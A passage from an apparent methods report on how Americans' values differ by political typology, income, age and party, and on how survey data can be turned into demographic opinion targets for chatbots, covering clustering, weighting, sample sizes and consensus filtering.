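|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward Progressives | 7% | 2% | 81% | 0% |
| Loyal Liberals | 11% | 4% | 33% | 3% |
| Left-Out Left | 12% | 15% | 65% | 7% |
| Order and Opportunity Left | 18% | 27% | 29% | 15% |
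| Tuned-Out Middle | 9% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Pragmatic and Polite Right | 11% | 46% | 16% | 27% |
| Unconventional Right | 12% | 43% | 24% | 51% |
| Faith First Conservatives | 12% | 83% | 17% | 68% |
| No Apologies Right | 9% | 73% | 11% | 81% |

Some gaps between groups on the same side of politics are larger than the 39-point average gap between the parties. Leftward Progressives and Loyal Liberals are both mostly liberal Democrats, yet they are 48 points apart on whether people control their financial success. On the right, Faith First Conservatives are 40 points more likely than the Unconventional Right to want abortion to be illegal, and 53% of the No Apologies Right say they like to see politicians on their side humiliate opponents, compared with 5% of the Pragmatic and Polite Right.

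The groups on the left and right do not match the parties exactly. About 15% of Republicans and Republican leaners hold values that put them in a group left of centre, and Kiley and colleagues found a similar share of Democrats on the right. The largest group, the Order and Opportunity Left, is 65% Democratic and 25% Republican.

F_ST estimates how much disagreement a simple left–right label misses. On abortion, dividing people into left, middle and right accounts for about 21% of the disagreement, and dividing them into the full nine groups accounts for 29%. On control over financial success, the figures are 10% and 19%, so about half of the disagreement that the nine groups account for is between groups in the same camp. A model that answers every question "as a Democrat" with one typical Democratic view would do especially badly on the second question.

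Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to belong to groups on the left, especially the Left-Out Left and Leftward Progressives, which is the youngest group. People aged 65 and over are far more likely to be in the Pragmatic and Polite Right or the No Apologies Right. These two groups are 54 points apart on deportation, so assuming that older people are more conservative is a poor way to predict an older person's views on immigration. The Pragmatic and Polite Right is the oldest of the nine groups, but it supports deportation much less than the Unconventional Right, which is younger than the other strongly conservative groups.

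Cluster analysis sorts people into groups that differ, so the method partly causes the wide gaps on the questions used to define the groups. It also produces as many groups as the researchers specify, whether or not the population has natural boundaries.

### Grouping people by their values

The same caution applies to a comparison in *Endogenous Partitions* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2023). Across 81 countries, dividing people into two groups by their values cut measured disagreement by about 40%, while dividing them by income cut it by 4.4%.

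The researchers took about 200 questions per country from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart and put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that vary most between people, to reduce each person's answers to a position on two dimensions. Disagreement between two people is the squared distance between their positions. An algorithm called k-means divided each population so that everyone was closer to the average of their own group than to that of the other. The reduction in disagreement is:

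r = 1 − (average disagreement within groups) / (disagreement in the whole population)

This is F_ST with distances in place of "same answer" or "different answer".

| Division | Reduction, average of 81 countries | Reduction, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups formed from values | 41.5% | 41.1% |
| Religion | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Party | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Income (tenths) | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Ethnicity | 3.4% | 1.5% |
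| Gender | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The comparison between values and income favors values, because the algorithm draws the value groups to make r as large as possible. Even a population without distinct camps would have a high r. If people's positions on one dimension follow a bell curve, splitting them at the mean removes 2/π, or 64%, of the disagreement. Desmet and colleagues measured only a slightly larger reduction, 69%, in the United States when they used a single dimension.

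The 41% also covers only the two dimensions on which people vary most. With 75 dimensions, which retain nearly all the information in the answers, sorting Americans into the two groups reduces disagreement by only 8.3%, leaving more than 90% of it within the groups.

The method can find real groups. When Desmet and colleagues pooled respondents from China, Zimbabwe and the United States and asked for three clusters, one cluster contained 97% of the Chinese, another 98% of the Zimbabweans and the third 80% of the Americans. Within the United States, the method finds two groups that differ most clearly in religion and in their views on homosexuality and abortion. The more religious group makes up about two thirds of the population. The groups differ by only two years in average age and a tenth of a step on a ten-step income scale, so a developer could not reconstruct them from people's ages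 and incomes. Their shares of Democrats, however, differ by 29 percentage points.

### Party as a cause and as a result

That link between value groups and party is recent. In 1995 the two groups differed by 5 points in their share of Democrats. Party accounted for less than 5% of disagreement on the two dimensions before 2000 and around 15% in the last decade of the data, which end in 2017. The share accounted for by the two value groups stayed near 40%. Desmet and colleagues conclude that the parties came to match an existing division in values, and that Americans did not grow further apart in their values. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Latent Polarization*, a later version of the work.

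Sorting alone can produce a wide party gap. Suppose 25 of the 50 people in each of two parties support a policy. If ten supporters in the first party switch places with ten opponents in the second, support becomes 30% in the first party and 70% in the second. F_ST rises from 0 to 16%, although nobody has changed their mind. Desmet and Wacziarg give the gradual move of Southern Democrats to the Republican Party as a real example.

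The stable 40% is weaker evidence that values did not change. Because r is a ratio, it would not change if every distance between people doubled. It would also stay about the same for any bell-shaped population whose two dimensions kept their relative importance. UC3nomics' *Understanding Social Divisions in the United States*, a summary of the same research, acknowledges that other political scientists believe the public has become substantially more polarised since the 1970s. It also describes an alternative division among Americans in 1981, which was based on institutions and economics, followed income more closely, and had disappeared by 2017. The finding that parties now match values more closely does not depend on who is right about polarisation.

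Values and party can become more closely aligned because people choose the party that fits their values, because they adopt the views of a party they already support, or because the parties change what they stand for. Surveys that question different people each time cannot distinguish the first two. In the Niskanen Center's *How political values and social influence drive polarization*, the political scientist Robert Lupton reports that core values have helped bring people's ideology and party into line, at least among conservatives, which supports the idea that people's values shape their choice of party.

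There is also evidence that group loyalties shape opinions. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, found that when a conflict between groups becomes salient, stereotypes amplify the groups' existing disagreements. When a group identity stops being salient, some people switch between the conservative and progressive sides.

Conformity and switching between groups may reinforce each other. In Desmet and Wacziarg's mathematical model, people feel pressure to conform to the majority of their group. Where they can change groups, someone with a minority view may leave for the group that shares it, which pushes the groups further apart than conformity alone would. The model fits the finding that divides grew by party and religion, which people can choose, but not by age or gender. However, the researchers used the model to interpret trends they had already observed, so the fit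 is not an independent test.

Party is a useful predictor for building a target, whatever causes the differences between parties. But sorting can make a party's distribution go out of date even if nobody's opinions change, because the party's membership changes. A target for "Republicans" based on answers from 1995 would describe a different set of people from today's Republicans.

### Ageing and generation

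An age gap in values may come from aging or from differences between generations. Suppose 60% of adults under 30 and 40% of those over 65 support a policy. If support falls as people age, today's young adults will end up at 40% too, and the national distribution need not change. If the difference is between generations, 60% of today's young adults will still support the policy when they are old, and national support will rise as they replace older generations. A single survey, such as Pew's of November 2025, would show the same gap in both cases.

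Repeated surveys only partly separate the effects of ageing, generation and changing times, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. Following people born in 1960 through successive surveys mixes the effects of ageing with those of changing times. Comparing 25-year-olds in 1990 with 25-year-olds in 2020 holds age constant but changes both the generation and the times. Dividing a steady trend among the three requires a further assumption, such as that ageing stops affecting a particular opinion after 30.

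Sudden changes are easier to interpret. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said homosexual relations are always wrong fell from 78% in 1987 to 39% in 2016. It fell by nearly 10 points between 1991 and 1993. Only about 2% of US adults turn 18 each year, so a more tolerant generation reaching adulthood could explain at most about 4 points of that two-year drop. Unless the samples were unusual, many people who were already adults must have changed their minds.

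In Desmet and Wacziarg's data, age's share of disagreement fell from 2.5% to 1.3%, which also counts against ageing as the whole explanation. The share should have stayed roughly constant if growing older changed people's values by the same amount in every generation and nothing else were happening. Either successive generations have become more alike, or events have moved the age groups closer together, or ageing now changes people less. A developer can match the values of today's under-30s without knowing which explanation is right, but would need to know in order to predict how long the match will last.

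## How much values differ by income

Family income accounts for only about 2% of Americans' disagreement in the General Social Survey, the same share as age. But lower- and upper-income Americans differ by up to 30 percentage points on some questions about the safety net. A statistical model can also correctly identify whether a person is rich or poor about three times in four from their answers to 83 questions. These figures differ so much because researchers compared different groups of people and combined their answers in different ways.

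### Questions that divide rich and poor

Gaps are widest where the government pays benefits directly. Nadeem (2024), in *Americans’ views of government aid to poor, role in health care*, a Pew report, compares three income groups:

| Share of US adults who say | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should provide more assistance to people in need | 56% | 36% | 31% |
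| Social Security should cover more people, with greater benefits | 53% | 39% | 23% |
| Government is responsible for ensuring health coverage for all | 73% | 62% | 63% |

Support for expanding Social Security, the public pension programme, differs more by income (a 30-point gap) than between Democrats and Republicans (22 points). Party matters more on assistance to people in need, which 60% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans want to increase. The comparison makes income look somewhat more important relative to party because it uses only the two ends of the income range.

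Some views on corporations and taxes differ little by income. In Pew Research Center's *Views of the economic system and social safety net* (2019), 73% of people with family incomes of at least $100,000 said major corporations have too much power, as did 72% of those with incomes below $30,000. Pew's *Most Americans continue to favor raising taxes on corporations, higher-income households* (2025) found that people at all income levels had similar views on raising those taxes.

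Whether income groups agree about health coverage depends on the measure. Most people in every group think the government is responsible for providing it, so a researcher who counts the policies that majorities favour would record agreement. A distributional target would include the 10-point difference between income groups.

### Guessing income from attitudes

In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) measure how much rich and poor people differ by how accurately a person's survey answers predict which group the person belongs to. They used 83 questions that the General Social Survey asked in 18 years between 1976 and 2016. They counted people as rich or poor if their household income was in the top or bottom quarter for households of the same type, such as two adults with children, and excluded everyone in between. With equal numbers of rich and poor people, random guessing would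 be right half the time.

The researchers fitted three prediction methods to 70% of the respondents, combined them, and guessed the income group of the remaining 30%. They repeated this 500 times for each year and averaged the results. They also made guesses from one topic at a time:

| Questions used | Correct guesses, 1976 | 1996 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 83 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| Life and trust | 66.3% | 68.3% | 67.6% |
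| Politics and religion | 69.4% | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| Marriage, sex and abortion | 60.4% | 57.9% | 63.0% |
| Law enforcement | 60.0% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| Civil liberties | 65.6% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Confidence in institutions | 62.8% | 62.1% | 59.4% |
| Government spending | 65.7% | 60.3% | 58.1% |

Overall accuracy rose by only two points in forty years. The upward trend across all 18 surveys is larger than chance would explain, but the clearest increase came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The views of rich and poor people diverged most on law enforcement and moved closer together on government spending.

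Whether people voted and whether they trust others were among the three most informative single answers in 1976, 1996 and 2016. Voting is a behaviour rather than a value, so the 76.8% partly measures differences in what people do. In 2016, knowing whether someone owned an iPhone was enough to guess their income group correctly 69.8% of the time, which is more accurate than guessing from any single topic in the table.

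Bertrand and Kamenica's accuracy is closely related to total variation distance (TV). With two groups of equal size, the best possible guesser is right this often:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

An accuracy of 76.8% therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.54 between the two groups' full sets of answers. Income's between-group share (F_ST) in 2016 was 1.7%, which for two equal groups and evenly split opinion means a gap of about 13 points on one question. Guessing someone's income group from that question alone would be right 56–57% of the time, but combining questions improves accuracy. If people's answers to different questions were unrelated within each income group, 31 questions with 13-point gaps would be enough to reach 77%. Real answers are related, so it would take more questions, though comparing only the top and bottom income quarters makes guessing easier.

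The two measures also treat rare answers differently. In an example from Bertrand and Kamenica, 0% of one group and 5% of another give some answer, while in a second pair of groups the shares are 10% and 20%. Total variation distance is larger for the second pair (0.10 versus 0.05), but F_ST is larger for the first (2.6% versus 2.0%) because people in that pair disagree so little overall.

The 76.8% is an estimate based on only 394 people in each year's comparison, and more data might improve the guesses. The survey often asked only two thirds of respondents a given question, and the researchers filled in the missing answers at random from the distribution for the respondent's own income group. These filled-in answers don't overlap with the person's other answers as real ones would, so they may raise the accuracy by making the groups slightly easier to tell apart.

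Income is a weak guide to a person's answer on most questions, even if many answers together predict income accurately. Bertrand and Kamenica predict income from many answers, whereas a developer who builds a target for low-income adults predicts each answer from income.

### Opposite income gaps inside the parties

Rich and poor people agree about corporations overall, but their views differ within each party. In the table, the row on corporate power compares people with family incomes under $30,000 to those with family incomes of $100,000 or more. The other rows compare Pew's lower- and upper-income groups. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

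| | Republicans, lower income | Republicans, upper income | Democrats, lower income | Democrats, upper income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations have too much power (2019) | 71% | 52% | 73% | 91% |
| Raise taxes on large businesses (2025) | 51% | about 33% | 72% | 91% |
| Raise taxes on household income over $400,000 (2025) | 48% | about 33% | 61% | 80% |
| Government should ensure health coverage (2024) | 56% | 29% | over 80% | over 80% |

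Higher-income Republicans are less critical of corporations than poorer Republicans, while higher-income Democrats are more critical than poorer Democrats, so the two differences cancel out in the national figures. The party gap on corporate power is 2 points among the lowest earners and 39 points among the highest. If each income group had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, party would account for almost none of the disagreement among the lowest earners and about 19% among the highest.

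As with education spending, separate figures for party and income are not enough to estimate the figure for each combination of the two. The figure is 62% for Republicans and 83% for Democrats, and it does not differ by income when party is ignored. Estimates that add the two effects are off by 8 to 10 points for every combination.

This cancelling also helps explain why Bertrand and Kamenica's method can find differences that a question-by-question comparison misses. On its own, the answer on corporate power is useless for guessing income. But a Republican who thinks corporations are too powerful is more likely to be poor, and a Democrat who thinks so is more likely to be rich. With equal numbers of rich and poor people in each party, guesses based on these two patterns would be right about 59% of the time.

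Nadeem found that the share of Republicans who hold the government responsible for health care coverage falls from 56% to 36% to 29% as income rises, while Democrats at every income level overwhelmingly hold it responsible. Democrats differ by income on how the government should provide coverage, with 57% of upper-income Democrats but only 43% of lower-income ones favouring a single national programme. An alignment target that recorded only whether people hold the government responsible would miss this disagreement.

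Opinion doesn't always shift in one direction as income rises. In 2019, Pew Research Center found that support for more assistance to people in need fell from 55% among those earning under $30,000 to 28% among those earning $75,000–$99,999, then rose to 34% among those earning $100,000 or more. Among Democrats, support was 14 points lower in the $75,000–$99,999 group than in the lowest income group, but only 6 points lower in the highest.

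On at least one economic question, support differed more by income than by party. The Nation's *The GOP's Class Divide on Austerity* describes a survey on the Bowles–Simpson plan, a proposal to reduce the US budget deficit that critics said would cut deeply into the safety net. Overall, 49% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans supported the plan. Among people earning under $50,000, support was 44% for Democrats and 47% for Republicans, but among those earning more than $350,000 it was 66% and 64%. The parties were within three points of each other at both income levels. The figures for the highest earners probably come from small samples, because so few Americans earn that much.

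The 2019 figures may also be out of date. Fry (2026), in *Americans’ Views of Economic Inequality, Its Causes and Who Should Fix It*, reports on a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. Among those who think there is too much inequality, the share who want to rebuild the economic system completely has grown since 2019.

### Income and the weight people give their values

Two people can give the same answers about abortion and health care and still vote for different candidates, because one cares more about abortion and the other about health care. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) argue that values are a luxury good, meaning that people give their values more weight relative to their material interests as they get richer. The claim is only about weight, and does not imply that poor people have weaker or more extreme values.

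To test this, the researchers surveyed 1,198 US voters on Prolific, an online platform. Respondents first chose the statement closest to their view on each of five social issues, such as immigration and abortion, and five economic ones, such as the minimum wage and health care. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues according to how much each would affect their choice of candidate.

Respondents gave social issues an average of 9.0 points each and economic issues 11.0. Those in the lowest income category (under $10,000) gave each social issue 8.4 points on average, and those in the highest ($150,000 or more) gave 1.1 points more, a difference of 13%. The five social issues together received 42 points from the poorest respondents and about 47 from the richest, so even the richest gave economic issues slightly more weight. The difference between income groups barely changed with age,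 sex, education and religiosity held constant.

Income alone explains almost none of the variation in these weights, and the gap between the least and most religious respondents is nearly three times as large as the gap by income. The sample had roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans but did not represent the country. Because every respondent had the same 100 points to allocate, the survey can't show whether rich and poor people differ in how much they care about politics overall.

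Enke and colleagues build the idea into a model of voting, in which a voter's utility is:

U = (1 − w(y)) × M + w(y) × P

M is how well policy serves the voter's material interests, and P is how well it fits the voter's values. The weight on values, w(y), rises with income y. The model assumes that Republicans offer the more conservative policy on both economic and social issues.

A rich voter with liberal values might gain 1 unit materially from a Republican win but lose 1 unit on values. If this voter gives values a weight of 0.6 and material interests a weight of 0.4, the Republican advantage is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so the voter leans Democratic. A poor voter with conservative values might instead lose 1 unit materially and gain 1 unit on values. If this voter gives values a weight of 0.4 and material interests a weight of 0.6, the Republican advantage is −0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2,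 so this voter also leans Democratic. If both voters weighted the two equally, neither would lean toward either party.

The model therefore predicts that rich moral liberals vote against their material interests more often than poor moral conservatives do. Popular accounts have focused on the second group, especially working-class Republican voters. Enke and colleagues tested the prediction using American National Election Studies data on elections from 1988 to 2020 and a 2016 survey of moral values. In both datasets, rich moral liberals were more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican.

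Values should also predict votes better among the rich. Among respondents in the top third of incomes in the 2016 data, the most morally conservative were 60 percentage points more likely to vote Republican than the most morally liberal. In the bottom third, the gap was 46 points. Among the most morally liberal quarter of voters, richer people were slightly less likely to vote Republican, whereas a model with fixed weights would predict that they were more likely to.

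Noisier answers from poorer people might produce the same pattern. But Enke and colleagues found no similar difference in the link between economic views and voting, which makes noise a less likely explanation. All their tests are correlational, though, and richer people may differ in other ways that affect how they vote, such as the news they follow.

The model would also explain part of the pattern within the parties. Higher income gives people a material reason to oppose redistribution, and it also leads them to put more weight on their moral values. Both effects move moral conservatives against redistribution, while the second moves moral liberals toward it. In the election studies, income was more than twice as strongly related to conservative economic views among people with above-average moral conservatism as among everyone else. This matches the results on health coverage, where views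 differ widely by income among Republicans but not among Democrats.

But rich Democrats and rich Republicans could also differ sharply because people choose a party that fits their views. A rich person who wants higher taxes on the rich, for example, has an obvious reason to be a Democrat. Enke and colleagues partly avoid this problem by grouping people by their moral values rather than by party.

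Although richer Americans are more likely to vote Republican, richer states are less likely to. Enke and colleagues suggest this happens because income has a stronger effect on voting in morally conservative states, which also tend to be poorer. A developer who used state averages to estimate how individuals vote would wrongly conclude that richer people are less likely to vote Republican.

If Enke and colleagues are right, income affects how much weight people give their values more than which values they hold. In their two datasets, the correlation between income and moral conservatism was close to zero (−0.04 and 0.06). Specific attitudes can still differ by income, as Bertrand and Kamenica's results on marriage, sex and abortion indicate. But a distributional target does not record how much weight people give their values, so it would leave out the part of the difference that Enke and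 colleagues emphasise.

### Whose preferences redistribution follows

Poorer people outside the United States also tend to want more redistribution. *Whose preferences matter for redistribution* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2024) used nearly 238,000 answers to the World Values Survey from 1995 to 2014. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-step scale between making incomes more equal and allowing larger income differences "as incentives for individual effort". The researchers ranked people in each country by a status index that combines income, education and self-described social class. Support for equality fell almost steadily from the bottom of the index to the top.

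Differences between countries were also large. In countries where the top 5% favoured equality more than the top 5% elsewhere, the bottom 5% usually favoured it more than the bottom 5% elsewhere. Across countries, the correlation was 0.54 between the bottom and top groups, 0.70 between the middle and top, and 0.78 between the bottom and middle. A low-status person's answer therefore depends a good deal on their country as well as their status.

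Maréchal and colleagues then compared these preferences with redistribution in 93 countries, measured as the percentage by which taxes and transfers reduce the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality. The preferences of the bottom 5% predicted redistribution best. On their own, they explained 30% of the variation between countries, compared with 15% for the middle 5% and 2% for the top 5%. Where the bottom group's average was one step higher on the scale, taxes and transfers reduced the Gini index by 6.6 percentage points more. These results contrast with the two dominant views of policymaking, that it follows the middle, as models of electoral competition predict, or that it follows the rich, whose resources give them more influence.

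Only the bottom group's preferences remained a significant positive predictor when the researchers included all three groups at once and held national income, population, democracy and initial inequality constant. The contrast with the top group is strong, but the evidence that the bottom group's preferences matter more than the middle group's is weaker. The difference between the bottom and middle groups was statistically significant only with the full set of controls, and it disappeared when total tax revenue replaced the reduction in inequality as the outcome.

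The result surprised specialists. When the researchers asked 140 leading economists to predict it, 45% chose the middle group, 37% the top and only 18% the bottom. Members of the US public gave almost the same answers.

None of this proves that governments respond to the poor. Poorer citizens may instead come to believe that redistribution works because they live in generous welfare states, or some feature of national culture may affect both policy and opinion. The pattern also holds in non-democratic countries, where voting is a less plausible explanation.

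In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared many policies adopted by the US government with the preferences of Americans at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. As Maréchal and colleagues summarise the work, the two groups agreed on many issues, but policy followed the richer group more closely. This conclusion differs from that of Maréchal and colleagues but does not directly contradict it, because they compared one kind of policy across many countries.

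When income groups agree on most issues, it is hard to measure how much influence each one has. Suppose rich and middle-income people want the same outcome on 90 of 100 proposals, and the government always sides with the rich on the other ten. Middle-income people would still get their way 90% of the time, so the government would seem to serve both groups well unless someone counted only the ten disputed proposals. Existing laws are a poor substitute for asking people what they want, because a developer cannot tell from a law alone which group's preferences it reflects.

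### Deciding who is rich

People can simply report their party, but income can be measured in several ways. A medical student and a retired surgeon may both have low incomes this year, but neither has much in common with someone who has been poor for life. Bertrand and Kamenica had data only on current income, so they also grouped people by education, a rough guide to lifetime earnings, and found broadly similar trends. Their results also changed little when they ranked people only against others within five years of their age.

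Common formulas adjust income for the number of people who live on it, which makes families with children more likely to count as poor. Bertrand and Kamenica point out that watching *SpongeBob SquarePants* would then become a sign of poverty. They largely avoid this problem by comparing households of the same type. Surveys also define income groups differently. The Pew figures for 2019 use fixed dollar amounts, while those for 2024 and 2025 use lower-, middle- and upper-income groups, so a difference between two surveys may not reflect a change in opinion.

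Some surveys ask for income in dollars, while others ask people to place themselves on a scale. Enke and colleagues asked respondents to choose an income bracket and also type in an amount, and the two methods gave very similar results. The income question that Maréchal and colleagues used has ten steps from the "lowest group" to the "highest group" in the country, so answers depend partly on whom people compare themselves with. Their index combines income with education and class. When they used income alone, only 56 countries had enough respondents. The results were similar but less precise, and the bottom group's preferences were no longer a significant predictor after the researchers accounted for initial inequality.

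Simple income splits like Pew's hold nothing else constant, so they can also reflect differences in age and education. In 2019, 46% of adults under 30 wanted more assistance to people in need, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. If low earners are younger than average, age accounts for part of the income gap on that question. As with the party and age gaps, this matters for explaining the difference or predicting how it will change, but not for matching the answers low-income adults give now.

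The very rich are the hardest group to study. A perfectly representative survey of 5,000 adults would include about 50 people from the top 1%, and if they split evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 14 points. But people with very high incomes generally do not answer surveys, and the top US bracket in the World Values Survey starts at only $175,000. Using separate US data, Maréchal and colleagues found that people with incomes above $750,000 had views on redistribution very similar to those of people earning $150,000–$200,000, though support continued to fall in the higher brackets. Ordinary high earners are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the very rich on redistribution specifically.

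## Choosing the population and estimating each group's distribution

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that can tell users what Americans, and particular groups of Americans, think about government aid to people in need. The developer can't just copy published percentages, because surveys differ in their dates and income groups and seldom combine income, age and party. Six choices come before any estimate. In this example they might be:

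1. Use: describing public opinion to users who ask about it.
2. Population: adults living in the United States.
3. Question: whether the government should provide more assistance, less, or about the same.
4. Grouping: five income groups, four age groups and two parties, which make 40 cells.
5. Weights: each cell counts in proportion to its share of the population.
6. Date: November 2025.

### Use and population

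The right population to survey depends on what the chatbot is for. If it describes national opinion, the right population is all adults. If it helps people apply for aid, applicants' views of what makes a good reply matter more, and a national survey reaches few applicants. The developer can check whether the target distribution matches the chatbot's users by asking them some of the survey questions. If their answers are far from the target, it represents a different population, which is a problem for a chatbot that advises applicants but not for one that reports national opinion.

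The developer also has to be able to reach the population. Kiley and colleagues sorted Americans into nine political groups using a survey of a Pew panel. Pew recruits the panel by post from an address list that covers an estimated 90–98% of the population. Of the panel members invited to take the survey, 92% answered, but the response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who ignored the original invitation to join the panel or later left it. The results therefore depend heavily on weighting, though the low response rate doesn't prove that they are biased.

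Surveying paid online workers is cheaper than running a national survey, and researchers can ask them questions about AI that national surveys omit. The chatbot ratings in PRISM came from such workers, recruited in late 2023. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the dataset included census-representative samples for the United States and the United Kingdom. A sample that matches the census on a few characteristics can still be unusual in others, such as time spent online. Researchers can detect a poor sample by comparing it with a known figure for the whole population that they didn't use to recruit or weight it, such as the share of people who receive a particular benefit.

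### What fixed answers miss

A survey question should be about as specific as the behaviour it will guide, because people agree more readily on aims than on policies. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked about 300 members of the US public to vote on objectives for how a language model should handle each of three kinds of mental health question. Support ranged from 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for an earlier policy on model behaviour in the same field. The researchers suspect that objectives are easier to agree on because voters don't have to predict a rule's effects. Selection also raised support, because the researchers developed the objectives from statements with broad support and dropped any that fell below a threshold. A target built on these objectives would be close to a single answer and would omit the disagreement about policy.

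The answer options also matter. In November 2025, 46% of Americans told Pew they would rather have a smaller government providing fewer services, and 53% preferred a bigger one providing more. A follow-up question let people say how far services should change. On that question, 34% wanted to reduce services, 46% wanted to expand them and 19% wanted to keep them about the same, an option the original question did not offer.

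The same question can produce different results online and by phone. When Pew asked in September 2019 whether the United States should consider its allies' interests even if that means compromising, 68% of online respondents said yes, compared with 59% of phone respondents.

Some disagreements are about what a word means. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' own descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, and nobody asked for the opposite. Most of these people wanted the model to be "factual" or "accurate". Others wanted it to present all sides and let them judge for themselves, to follow expert consensus, or to rely on peer-reviewed science. Some wanted facts even where "political correctness" stood in the way. No single reply can satisfy all these participants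 on a question where experts agree but many other people don't. One participant asked a model about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda.

PRISM participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how important it is that a model "produces factual and informative responses". Two people could both answer 100 and want opposite replies about vaccines. *PRISM-X* (2026) helps by separating requests for factual truth from requests for honesty and for admitting uncertainty, but people who all want factual truth can still disagree about whom to believe.

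Free text also has weaknesses. The 49% are people who thought to mention truthfulness, and many of the rest may take it for granted. Coding the answers is also subjective. Two people coded the same tenth of the answers, and their agreement averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can combine the methods by collecting free answers from a small group, writing fixed options that cover the different meanings, and putting those options to a representative sample. If people who pick the same option then disagree about a concrete reply, the question is still too vague.

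### Grouping by demographics or by answers

Demographic groups are easier to work with because people know their age and roughly know their income, censuses count many of these groups, and a critic can check who belongs to each. The boundaries still require judgment. Kiley and colleagues adjust income for household size and local prices, and define "middle income" for a family of three as about $51,900 to $155,600. Because of the price adjustment, a family of three earning $45,000 has a middle income in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, but a lower income in San Francisco.

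The drawback of demographic groups is that their members still disagree about most things. Groups formed from people's answers differ more sharply, but they are harder to use. The developer has to ask each person a long list of questions to place them in a group, and no census measures how large the groups are. Kiley and colleagues also warn that the choice of algorithm, the coding of the answers and even the order of respondents can change the groups, although the versions they tried had much in common. They formed the groups from registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, then assigned everyone else to the most similar group.

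Demographic groups work well when outsiders need to check the target, or when a chatbot's users ask about "young people" or "Republicans". Grouping people by their answers is better for finding viewpoints that demographics miss. Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing whether these answer-based groups reappear when the data are resampled, carry over to new questions, and predict answers better than simple demographics do. Demographic groups are too broad if opposite views cancel out within them, as happened when Pew compared rich and poor people's views of corporations without separating respondents by party.

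Published tables rarely cover combinations of attributes, so the developer usually needs individual respondents' answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) rebuilt distributions for such combinations from the records of two international surveys.

### Weights and date

Weights correct for some groups answering surveys less often than others. Pew adjusts its sample to match outside figures for age, education, race, religion, the 2024 vote and party within age groups, among other things, but not for income. Suppose the sample ends up with 20% lower-income, 50% middle-income and 30% upper-income people, while the population is 30%, 50% and 20%. Nadeem found that 56%, 36% and 31% of these groups, respectively, support more assistance, so the national estimate would be 38.5% instead of 41%. The estimate for lower-income people would be unaffected because it comes only from their own answers.

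Weighting on more characteristics reduces such errors, but the estimates become noisier because some respondents count many times as much as others. Pew therefore trims the most extreme weights. Comparing the estimates with known totals not used in the weighting can reveal mistakes, as it can for the choice of population.

The survey date matters more for some subjects than for others. The share of Americans who called illegal immigration a very big problem was 28% in June 2020, 51% in May 2024 and 36% in November 2025. Over the same period, the share who said this about the federal budget deficit stayed between 47% and 57%. A developer can reasonably combine several years of answers about the deficit to get more people per cell. But averaging the 2020 and 2024 figures on immigration would give about 40%, which is off by more than 10 points for both years. A small repeat survey will show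 when a target is this far out of date.

### How many people each cell contains

Splitting even a large survey into forty cells leaves a small sample in each. For a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of people in the cell.

| Respondents | Average per cell | Margin for an average cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 37.5 | 16 points |
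| 10,357 | 259 | 6 points |
| 42,700 | about 1,070 | 3 points |

The middle row is the size of Kiley and colleagues' survey. The margins assume equal cells and simple random sampling, which real surveys don't have. Pew's published margin for all 10,357 respondents is 1.3 points, while simple random sampling would give just under 1.0. Pew's sample is therefore only as precise as a simple random sample of about 5,700 people, which raises the margin for an average cell from 6 points to about 8. A cell of 65 people, a quarter of the average size, would have a margin of about 16.

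Comparisons between cells are even less certain. The margin of error for the difference between two cells of average size is nearly 12 points, wider than the 10-point gap Pew found between age groups on a typical question about political values.

### Keeping only the cells that agree

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, describe a way of training models to answer as people with particular backgrounds, using cells much smaller than these. They began with the World Values Survey and measured how much people in the same country disagree, using entropy:

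H = −Σ over answers of p × ln(p)

Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread out. The education-spending question, with its 54–34–8–4 split, has an entropy of 1.03. Nearly half of the World Values Survey questions had an entropy above 1.0 in the United States, so a single "American" answer would summarize them poorly.

The researchers then ranked attributes by how well they predict answers and found that religion, income and occupation can be much more informative than country. But income can rank above country and still be a weak predictor of a person's views, as the General Social Survey suggests, where income accounts for only 2% of disagreement.

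Zhu and colleagues described each respondent by eleven attributes. Within one country, their categories for gender, age, marital status, parenthood, education, occupation, type of employer and income allow 77,760 combinations, without counting religion and language. When people with the same profile answered a question differently, the researchers discarded that profile's answers to that question. This removed about 9% of the data, and they call the remainder a high-consensus set.

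Much of that consensus is probably an artefact of very small groups. Only about 33% of the data came from profiles shared by more than one person. If both percentages refer to the same data, roughly three quarters of the remaining answers came from profiles with a single respondent, where disagreement was impossible. Even two people who share a profile will agree half the time by chance on an evenly split yes/no question.

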